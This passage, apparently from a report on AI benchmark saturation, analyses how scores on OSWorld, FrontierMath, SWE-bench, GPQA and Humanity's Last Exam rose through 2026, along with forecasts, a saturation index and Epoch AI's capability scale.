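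Many other instructions are ambiguous. In one task, the model must align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Epoch AI found that guessing the intended meaning was often by far the hardest part of a task.

About another 10% of the tasks have serious errors. Some graders are too strict, like one that requires a car rental to start at noon when the instruction gives only the dates. Others are too lax. For a task to "zoom out a little bit", the grader accepts any reduction, even if it makes the spreadsheet unreadable.

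### Above the baseline

OSWorld could still distinguish between models after they had passed the students' score of 72.36%. The six general models added to the maintainers' board between 20 April and 1 August 2026 that worked without extra coding tools all exceeded that score. They ranged from 73.1% for Kimi K2.6 to 86.0% for Fable 5, a difference of about 47 tasks. The top two, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were only 2.6 points apart, too close to rank with confidence.

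It is unclear how far scores can rise above 90%. If models could not pass any of the tasks with serious errors, the highest possible score would be about 90%, which Intelligence Indeed's system has already reached. Lax graders raise that limit because they let a model pass a task without doing it properly.

A high success rate also doesn't show how the model worked. Abhyankar and colleagues found in June 2025 that agents often took tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Dong found that agents still misplaced clicks, which was the most common error in 2024.

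XLANG Lab released a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI used it to present the computer skills of GPT-6 Astra.

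## FrontierMath scores, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 no model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath. By September 2026 the best scores were about 94% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest set. The 2024 and 2026 figures come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI replaced version 1 with version 2 on 12 June 2026, after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The corrections generally raised models' scores, so plotting both versions as one line would overstate the models' progress.

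### Version 1, November 2024 to spring 2026

The table covers Tiers 1 to 3 only.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | Epoch AI, first release |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 25.2% | OpenAI's own run |
| April 2025 | o3 (released) | about 10% | Epoch AI, 290 problems |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 15–19% | Epoch AI, 290 problems |
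| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | Epoch AI, 290 problems |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | Epoch AI, ten times the usual token limit |
| December 2025 | Best model | 40.7% | Record at the end of the year |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | about 50% | Reported figure |

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024 with results for six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Top models already scored above 90% on older mathematics tests such as GSM-8K and MATH.

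How fast FrontierMath scores rose in 2025 depends on which o3 score is used as the baseline. GPT-5's 24.83% (72 of 290 problems) was the highest result Epoch AI had listed by September, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). That is no improvement on OpenAI's 25.2% for o3 nine months earlier, but Epoch AI's own runs show a rise from at most 19% in April.

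GPT-5 later scored 29% with a larger token allowance. Epoch AI explains that the model had exceeded the standard run's limit of 100,000 tokens on 3% of the problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so some of the four-point gain may be luck.

By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the problems on these tiers at least once. Version 1 scores never passed that share, so the later records of 40.7% and about 50% could in principle reflect greater reliability on problems that models had already solved. Epoch AI had proposed this comparison to distinguish greater reliability from new ability.

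### Why o3 has two scores

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives its FrontierMath score as 25.2% and notes that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public the same day. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The 15-point gap is far too large to be due to chance on a test of this size.

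The two tests used different models. In *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI described the o3 it released as "tuned for speed".

OpenAI and Epoch AI probably also used different amounts of computing. In a statement quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have run a more powerful internal scaffold or let the model compute for longer on each problem. OpenAI's December results had included a range of scores, and the lower bound matched Epoch AI's later figure. Most news reports quoted only the upper bound, 25.2%.

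The set of problems had changed as well. Epoch AI tested on 290 problems from February 2025 and thought OpenAI might have used the 180 in the November 2024 release. The different problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. A 10% score on 290 problems is about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, the score on those would be only 16%.

December's lower bound suggests that computing effort mattered a great deal, but the published scores do not separate its effect from that of the change in model. Epoch AI's 10% is the better figure for a consistent curve because most later version 1 scores come from the same tester and the same 290 problems. Even then, the order of models can look odd, as in the April results, where o3 came third behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

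### Version 2, from June 2026

Version 2 shows almost no rise in scores because they were already high when it was announced. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it on 12 June and reported that Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The models ranked in a similar order on both versions.

By September the best score had reached 94%, according to Todd (2026), a writer on AI forecasting, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd doesn't say which tiers his FrontierMath scores cover, but his figure of 40% for the end of 2025 matches the record on Tiers 1 to 3, so the 94% is presumably for the same tiers. The model was presumably GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model that month. The rise from 87% to 94% is about 20 of the 285 private problems in those tiers, which is large enough to count as a real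 improvement.

The best published score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from about 50% in the spring to 87% by 12 June. Fable 5 was a stronger model than GPT-5.4 Pro, and the test had become fairer. Measuring how much each contributed to the rise would require scores for the same model on both versions of the test.

### Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

Epoch AI added Tier 4 because models were solving problems in the first three tiers sooner than the organisers had expected. In May 2025 it flew about thirty people, including the mathematician Yang-Hui He, to Berkeley to write problems for the new tier. He (2026) recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that each problem was meant to be one that a professional mathematician would work on, or would give to a collaborator or an advanced postdoc.

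| Date | System | Solved | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | – | about 5% | 1 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% | 1 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 48% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 88% | 2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 2 |

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, models had solved only three of the 50 problems across all attempts. Even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. The launch figures come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI on 12 September 2026.

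GPT-5 Pro's record that autumn shows how much results on a small test can vary between runs. Epoch AI ran the model twice, once through the ChatGPT website and once on Epoch's usual scaffold. It solved six problems each time, but only four were the same.

The 48% in May 2026 came from an agent system with no limit on tokens or model calls, so it is not directly comparable with a single model's score in a standard run. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a blind test in which Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers without the developers seeing either. By October 2025, models had collectively solved nine of the 48 problems. The new system solved 23 in one evaluation, so at least 14 of them were problems that no model had solved seven months earlier. Better reliability on previously solved problems cannot explain those 14, and neither can the corrections, which came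 later.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that two of the 43 Tier 4 problems in version 2 are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. Each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Fable 5's score has a standard error of about five points, so small disagreements between sources mean little. For example, OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 87.8% and henry gives 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the same day as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It solved four more problems than Fable 5. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on only those four problems, one or the other would solve all four about one time in eight, so the lead is weak evidence that Astra is better at such problems. Its lead over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is stronger evidence. Sol scored 83.0%, about six problems fewer than Astra, and the same reasoning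 gives a chance of one in 32. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which slightly favours lucky runs on a test this short.

Astra missed one problem in OpenAI's run but solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. With that, models had solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI had used the same word in its launch announcement.

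### What the ratings of difficulty measured

In 2025, models solved a smaller share of the problems that mathematicians had rated harder. Epoch AI found that the share of problems ever solved fell with each step from Tier 1 to Tier 3, and in October the best single-run score on Tier 4 was less than half the best on Tiers 1 to 3. That gap had closed by June 2026, when Fable 5 scored 87% and 88% on the two sets. By September, the record score was higher on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1 to 3.

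That last reversal is within the noise. A model that solves 94% of problems would be expected to miss two or three out of 41, and Astra missed one. Still, Tier 4 did not appear harder for the strongest models. This may be partly because the audit dropped 14% of Tier 4's problems and less than 2% of the others, which could have changed the mix of problems. But models were already making progress on Tier 4 before the audit, with 23 problems solved in May.

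The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 tried to make it hard for AI in particular. At a symposium that many of them attended, they worked with colleagues in nearby fields to strengthen their problems against the strategies models then used. Epoch AI says judges awarded a prize for the best problem, based partly on which ones they expected to resist AI. The problems held up well against 2025 models but poorly against 2026 models, which the writers could not test against.

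These problems are hard for people largely because they demand specialised knowledge. Other mathematicians reportedly could not understand a public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono unless they knew both analytic and algebraic number theory. A model trained on the literature of every field is less likely to lack the knowledge it needs. Results from Tiers 1 to 3 support this. ChatGPT Agent was the only system in Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison that could search the web, and it solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI's explanation is that some problems require adapting obscure results, which a search can find.

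Scores may also have risen because many problems had an easy route that their authors had missed. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that a good share of the problems turned out to need few ideas, so outsiders who can't see the problems can't tell what a higher score means. A jump from 30% to 60% might come from much better reasoning or from solving more problems of this kind. According to henry, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had always tried numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. This evidence comes from only one problem.

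He draws a much stronger conclusion from the Tier 4 scores, that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. But the mathematicians who wrote the Tier 4 problems already knew the answers, and GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*. Mathematicians' difficulty ratings for problems with known answers are weak evidence of how models will do on open problems.

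### How long people expected it to last

The mathematicians who first saw the problems expected them to last for years. By one recollection, the feeling at the launch was that the benchmark would be safe for that long and that models would not get past 5%. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, told Besiroglu and colleagues that solving the problems in the near term would probably take either a specialist or a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. According to henry, Tao also thought AI might not solve the hardest ones, in Tier 3, for several years. Twenty-two months after the launch, models had reached 94% on Tiers 1 to 3 combined. They were failing about 17 problems, so at most about 17 in Tier 3 remained unsolved.

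Epoch AI was bolder about Tier 4, describing some of its problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*). AI solved the last one after 14 months.

In interviews with Epoch AI from the same period, Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years, and Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. These predictions are about research, so FrontierMath scores should not be used to judge them.

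Several forecasts named a score and a date:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the start of 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Autumn 2025 | 70% in the first half of 2026 | About 50% on version 1, 87% on version 2 |
| Manifold market (Tier 4) | By February 2026 | 4% chance of 90% or more by the end of 2026 | 97.6% in September 2026 |

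The earliest of these forecasts was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI-related careers and many of whom expected fast progress. Respondents saw a starting score of 2%, which was updated to 24% after o3.

Todd made his forecast about seven months later, with more data, and did much worse. Models passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel he had joined, so the error was widely shared. Todd blames two mistakes. He could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The timing may also have contributed,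 because in August 2025 the best score was still about where OpenAI had put o3 the previous December, and anyone who took that figure at face value would have seen eight months without progress.

Forecasters could also overestimate the pace of progress. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved to "No". Fable 5 passed 85% on version 2 of the benchmark less than six months after the deadline.

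Even in early 2026, forecasters underestimated how fast Tier 4 scores would rise. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* thought the best score by the end of the year was most likely to be 60–70%, and gave a 13% chance to anything above 80%. The market's rules allowed for a corrected version of the test if it was of comparable difficulty, so traders could have accounted for a revision.

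Epoch AI's projection of 70% in the first half of 2026 is the hardest to evaluate, because the test changed 18 days before the deadline. In October 2025, Epoch AI considered the projection plausible because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once and only had to do so more reliably. In spring 2026, scores on version 1 were still about 20 points below the projection. Fable 5 exceeded it by 17 points on version 2 the day Epoch AI released that version.

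## Did these benchmarks last longer than question sets?

SWE-bench outlasted the question set released closest to it, but FrontierMath did not. SWE-bench scores took 30 months to pass 90%, about six months longer than scores on GPQA, a science test released the same autumn. FrontierMath scores passed 90% after 22 months. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader question set released two months after FrontierMath, was still about 65%. The comparison also depends on what counts as the end of a benchmark's life.

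### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models could still pull ahead. The definition doesn't use human scores. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended when a new type of model arrived.

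The index compares the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>. It first estimates the standard error of each score on a benchmark with *n* tasks:

SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*<sup>α</sup>)

It then combines the two errors, divides the gap between the scores by the result, and converts the ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

SE<sub>Δ</sub> = √(SE(*s*<sub>1</sub>)² + SE(*s*<sub>5</sub>)²)

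*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/SE<sub>Δ</sub>

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* is 1 when the first and fifth models are tied, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low when *S* is below 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The exponent α sets how much benchmark size counts. At α = 1, the first formula is the ordinary standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, so a benchmark of 500 tasks is treated as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and at α = 1 the largest would have standard errors so small that they would hardly ever look saturated.

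This choice makes a large difference for SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI tested nearly all of its 88 entries with the same minimal scaffold. On 1 September 2026 the top five were Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, Grok 4.6 at 95.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 95.4%. The gap between first and fifth is 1.6 points, or eight tasks. At α = 0.5 the gap's standard error is 5.7 points, so *R* is 0.28 and *S* is 0.92. At α = 1 the standard error is 1.2 points, so *R* is 1.32 and *S* is 0.17. Using Anthropic's own scores for Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, 96.0% and 93.9%, *S* is 0.90 at α = 0.5 and 0.10 at α = 1.

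The same five scores therefore count as very high saturation under one setting and low saturation under the other. The "low" label is misleading, because even at α = 1 the first and fifth models on Verified are only 1.3 standard errors apart. A difference is significant by the usual 95% test only if the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an *S* of about 0.02.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how the choice of α affects all their benchmarks. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 leaves the ranking largely intact (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the number of "highly saturated" benchmarks depends heavily on α.

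The index also uses the best score so far in place of an independent measure of the ceiling, so a tie halfway up the scale looks the same as a tie at the top. In February 2026 the three leading scores on Verified were 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.6%. *S*, calculated from first and third place, was above 0.98 for both values of α, which is higher than in September, when the top score was 97.0%. A reader who relied on the index alone would have concluded that the benchmark was saturated before the top score rose another 16 points.

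### Ties and ceilings in September 2026

The same calculation gives different results for the four benchmarks in the matched pairs. The scores for FrontierMath Tier 4 and GPQA Diamond, the GPQA subset that developers usually report, come from OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam come from that table and one that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents.

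| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Fifth score | *S* at α = 0.5 | *S* at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 97.0% | 95.4% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.0% | 93.7% | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 65.0% | 63.6% | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 0.18 | under 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues list 564 questions for GPQA Diamond instead of 198. With 564 questions, *S* would be 0.88 and 0.05, and the usual test would still not distinguish first from fifth.

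GPQA Diamond and Verified meet both conditions for saturation because scores are high and no model is clearly ahead. Vals AI has therefore stopped running Verified on new models. In its results, ten models from six developers passed 90%, so the climb above that mark was not limited to Anthropic.

Humanity's Last Exam appears to have stagnated. In Akhtar and colleagues' earlier data, its top five models spanned 11.4 points and *S* was 0.22. By September 2026 the top five spanned 1.4 points, with about a third of the questions still unsolved. But all five are Claude models, and two share the same weights, so the narrow gap may reflect one company's models more than the exam. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%.

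Tier 4, by contrast, still separates Astra from most of its rivals. Astra solved almost all 41 problems, while the fifth model in OpenAI's table solved only 30. But the test has almost no room left to measure a model better than Astra.

### Why MMLU is a poor comparison

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, lasted longer than any of these. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks its scores from 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. OpenAI's later models improved on that only slightly. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, and GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the effective ceiling is near 93%. Lee says developers stopped reporting MMLU scores over the following year.

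MMLU took about 39 months to reach 90%, when Google announced a score of 90.0% for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. SWE-bench took 30 months to reach the same mark, even though it started 42 points lower. These times alone don't show that question sets last longer than agentic benchmarks, because SWE-bench came out in late 2023 and models were improving faster for most of the time it was in use.

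One measure of that pace is an estimate by METR, a research group, of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before models usually fail it. Lee reports METR's estimates as about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The length doubled about every seven months up to GPT-4 and about every five months after it. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean the length doubled in under six months on average.

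Two equally hard benchmarks, one released in 2020 and the other in 2023, would still have had different lifespans because they would have faced different successions of models. Comparing benchmarks released within weeks of each other largely removes this problem.

### Two pairs of the same age

The table gives the month in which a reported score first passed each mark, with the months since release in brackets. SWE-bench's first score is for the full set, and its later scores are for Verified. FrontierMath's scores are for Tiers 1 to 3. OSWorld is not paired with a benchmark of the same age, but its dates give context for the others.

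| Benchmark | Released | First score | 50% | 80% | 90% | Best by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 1.96% | December 2024 (14) | November 2025 (25) | April 2026 (30) | 97.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | March 2024 (4) | December 2024 (13) | November 2025 (24) | 96.0% |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | Spring 2026, approximately | June 2026 (19) | September 2026 (22) | 94% |
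| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | April 2026 (15) | Not reached | Not reached | 65.0% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.24% | August 2025 (16) | April 2026 (24) | July 2026 (27) | 90.2% |

The GPQA dates come from developers' announcements: 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus, 87.7% for the o3 preview and 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

#### SWE-bench and GPQA

Models reached each mark first on GPQA, partly because random guessing scores about 25% on its four-option questions. GPT-4's 38.8% is what it would score by solving about 18% of the questions and guessing on the rest. Even 18% is well above Claude 2's 1.96% on SWE-bench.

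After reaching 50%, models improved faster on SWE-bench than on GPQA, getting to 90% in 16 months rather than 20. The difference was greatest between 80% and 90%, which took under five months on SWE-bench and eleven on GPQA. SWE-bench lasted longer overall because models scored below 50% on it for its first year, whereas they reached 50% on GPQA in four months.

The scaffold affects these dates. On Vals AI's standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, below the 80.9% Anthropic reported. Opus 4.7, from April 2026, scored 82.0%, and Fable 5, from June, scored 95.0%. On this scaffold, models passed 80% on Verified about five months later than developers' scores suggest, and passed 90% about two months after that.

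The starting date matters even more. Scores took 20 months to reach 90% after Verified's release in August 2024, compared with 24 months for GPQA, so Verified itself had a shorter useful life. But October 2023 is a fairer starting date for a matched comparison, because the tasks already existed then and Claude 2 had already failed nearly all of them.

Another way to compare the two is to ignore dates and look at models that took both tests. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fits a line to 34 models with scores available by March 2026:

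GPQA score = 0.513 × Verified score + 46.4

On average, a model with 50% on Verified would score about 72% on GPQA, and one with 80% would score about 87%. On this line, the GPQA score is higher until both reach about 95%. The timing of the top scores fits this pattern. The o3 preview raised them past 80% on GPQA and 50% on Verified at the same time, and in November 2025 the top GPQA score passed 90% within a week of the top Verified score passing 80%.

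The fit is loose, with a correlation of 0.72, and the prediction for a single model can be off by 16 points in either direction. Most of the scores also come from the developers. The line shows the general order in which the two tests saturated, but it cannot reliably predict one score from the other.

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that GPQA wasn't really saturated until the winter of 2025, two years after its release. He considers this a good result for a test made before today's reasoning models. He notes that OpenAI's o1 caused a big jump in GPQA scores but completely saturated some mathematics tests that were meant to be hard. His interviewer estimates that most current benchmarks last a few months and very good ones a year or two. SWE-bench and GPQA are both at or above the top of that range.

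#### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both reached 50% in the spring of 2026, though scores on the exam had started higher. According to Lee, the best score on the exam was 13.4%, by o3-mini, at its release and 44.7%, by Gemini 3.1, on 2 April 2026. Five days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which R&D World lists at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Because tools add several points, some model may have passed 50% with tools before April.

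FrontierMath's best score then rose from about 50% to 94% by September, partly because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools hardly moved, from 64.7% in April to 65.0% in September. It is unclear from the dates alone whether the unsolved questions on Humanity's Last Exam are harder than FrontierMath's or have wrong answers in the key.

Comparing FrontierMath with Humanity's Last Exam provides little evidence about agentic benchmarks, because the two tests have similar formats. In both, the model works towards a single answer, can use tools on the way, and has its answer compared with a key by a grader. The clearest difference is that FrontierMath contains only mathematics, while Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects. The comparison does show that a question set can outlast one of the hardest mathematics tests available. SWE-bench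 and GPQA are the only pair here that matches an agentic benchmark with an ordinary question set, and one pair is not enough to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject.

The same percentage also means different things on different benchmarks. The essay *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* points out that designers stretch some parts of the scale and compress others by choosing which tasks to include and how to weight them. If most of a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, scores will rise quickly once models reach that level. The quick climb from 80% to 90% on SWE-bench could reflect such a cluster of tasks, faster progress in programming, or both.

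### Evidence from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied a wider sample. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met their other criteria, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

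The sample includes SWE-bench, FrontierMath, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. OSWorld is missing because the study covers only text-based benchmarks.

Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and the team compared these with its saturation index. The main results were:

| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five | The trend is not statistically significant by itself |
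| Number of tasks | Larger benchmarks were less saturated | The index depends on the number of tasks |
| Answer format | No meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open-ended benchmarks | Open-ended does not mean agentic |
| Private test data | No meaningful difference between 56 public and 4 private benchmarks | Only four were private |
| Expert curation | Less saturation than others of similar age | Age differs between the groups |
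| Several languages | Less saturation before allowing for age | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, a benchmark's age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation. Once they allowed for age, popularity was not significantly linked to saturation, whether measured by citations or by appearances in developers' reports. They suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even without leaked answers. But they cannot tell from their data whether adaptation explains the effect of age, because models have also had more time to improve since older tests were released.

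The finding on size follows partly from how the index is calculated. If Verified had 2,500 tasks instead of 500 and the leading models had the same scores, its *S* at α = 0.5 would fall from 0.92 to 0.84. The effect is real in the sense that larger benchmarks measure small differences more precisely, but it does not mean that their tasks take models longer to master.

The result on private data does not fully support Akhtar and colleagues' warning to benchmark designers not to rely on hidden test sets for long-term protection. The study included only four private benchmarks, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

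Expert curation is the most promising of the design choices, and Burnham's account of GPQA fits this view. He attributes how long the test lasted to its expensive preparation, in which specialists reviewed each question and tried those from other fields. But there are counterexamples. Akhtar and colleagues also class MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, as written by experts, and its *S* is 0.92. They say ARC-AGI had resisted saturation despite long exposure, but by September 2026 OpenAI listed five models between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

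Regular updates did not guarantee a spread of scores either. LiveBench replaces its questions to limit contamination, yet its top five models all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues treat this as stagnation.

These results don't directly show whether agentic benchmarks last longer. The study recorded which benchmarks were agentic but doesn't report how they compared with the others. It also measures how close the top models were at one moment, not how long a benchmark took to saturate. A test that stayed useful for five years and one that stayed useful for five months could have the same *S* today.

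### Plateaus below the top

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) comes closest to comparing benchmarks by kind of task. It applies the same index to benchmarks of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Nearly all the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Question sets fell into two groups. On ambiguous ones, such as Natural Questions, the leading models were tied, with scores far from perfect. High-scoring sets of simpler questions, such as SimpleQA, were less saturated.

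Majumdar explains the pattern with a "reliability ceiling", *R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*), which is the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the right output *Y* that the prompt *X* removes. A fully specified program or proof has a ceiling of 1, because the prompt determines which outputs are correct. An underspecified bug report or a factual question may have a lower ceiling, but extra information can raise it. For creative writing, extra information can't raise the ceiling all the way to 1, because readers disagree about what is good.

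By this account, neither SWE-bench nor Humanity's Last Exam has a permanent limit below 100% if its tests or answer key are correct. Access to more information should also raise scores on factual questions. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.4% to 52.2%, and Mythos 5's from 59.0% to 64.5%. These gains are consistent with the theory, but tools that search for facts may also run calculations, and the scores do not separate the two effects.

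## How task difficulty and task length set the pace

Scores on a benchmark stay near zero until models can do its easiest tasks, then climb until they can do the hardest. Scores stay near zero longer when the easiest tasks are further beyond current models, and the climb takes longer when the tasks vary more in difficulty. MMLU scores didn't start near zero, since GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but they took a long time to climb. FrontierMath Tier 4 scores started near zero and then rose from 13% to 88% in eight months.

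### A common scale for models and benchmarks

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts both quantities into one equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty, because models then master them at about the same time.

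The score is 10% when α(*C* − *D*) is −2.2 and 90% when it is +2.2. If the best models gain *g* units of capability a year, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/(α*g*) years. *D* is not in that formula, so if every task were harder by the same amount, the climb would start later but take the same number of years.

Epoch AI and its co-authors at Google DeepMind fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values that gave the smallest squared errors. Only relative positions matter, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. The fit used no dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A line with one bend puts the rate at 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, which would make any later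 climb about twice as fast.

Epoch AI also publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses data from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* for three mathematics tests. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and Mock AIME imitates the AIME student contest.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (version 1) |
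|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.0 | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | – | 38% | 6% |
| o3 | 144.3 | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K's difficulty is about 111 on this scale and Mock AIME's is about 138. FrontierMath's is above 150, but the exact figure is uncertain because no AI model in the data scored more than 27%. Epoch AI warns that its statistical model probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason.

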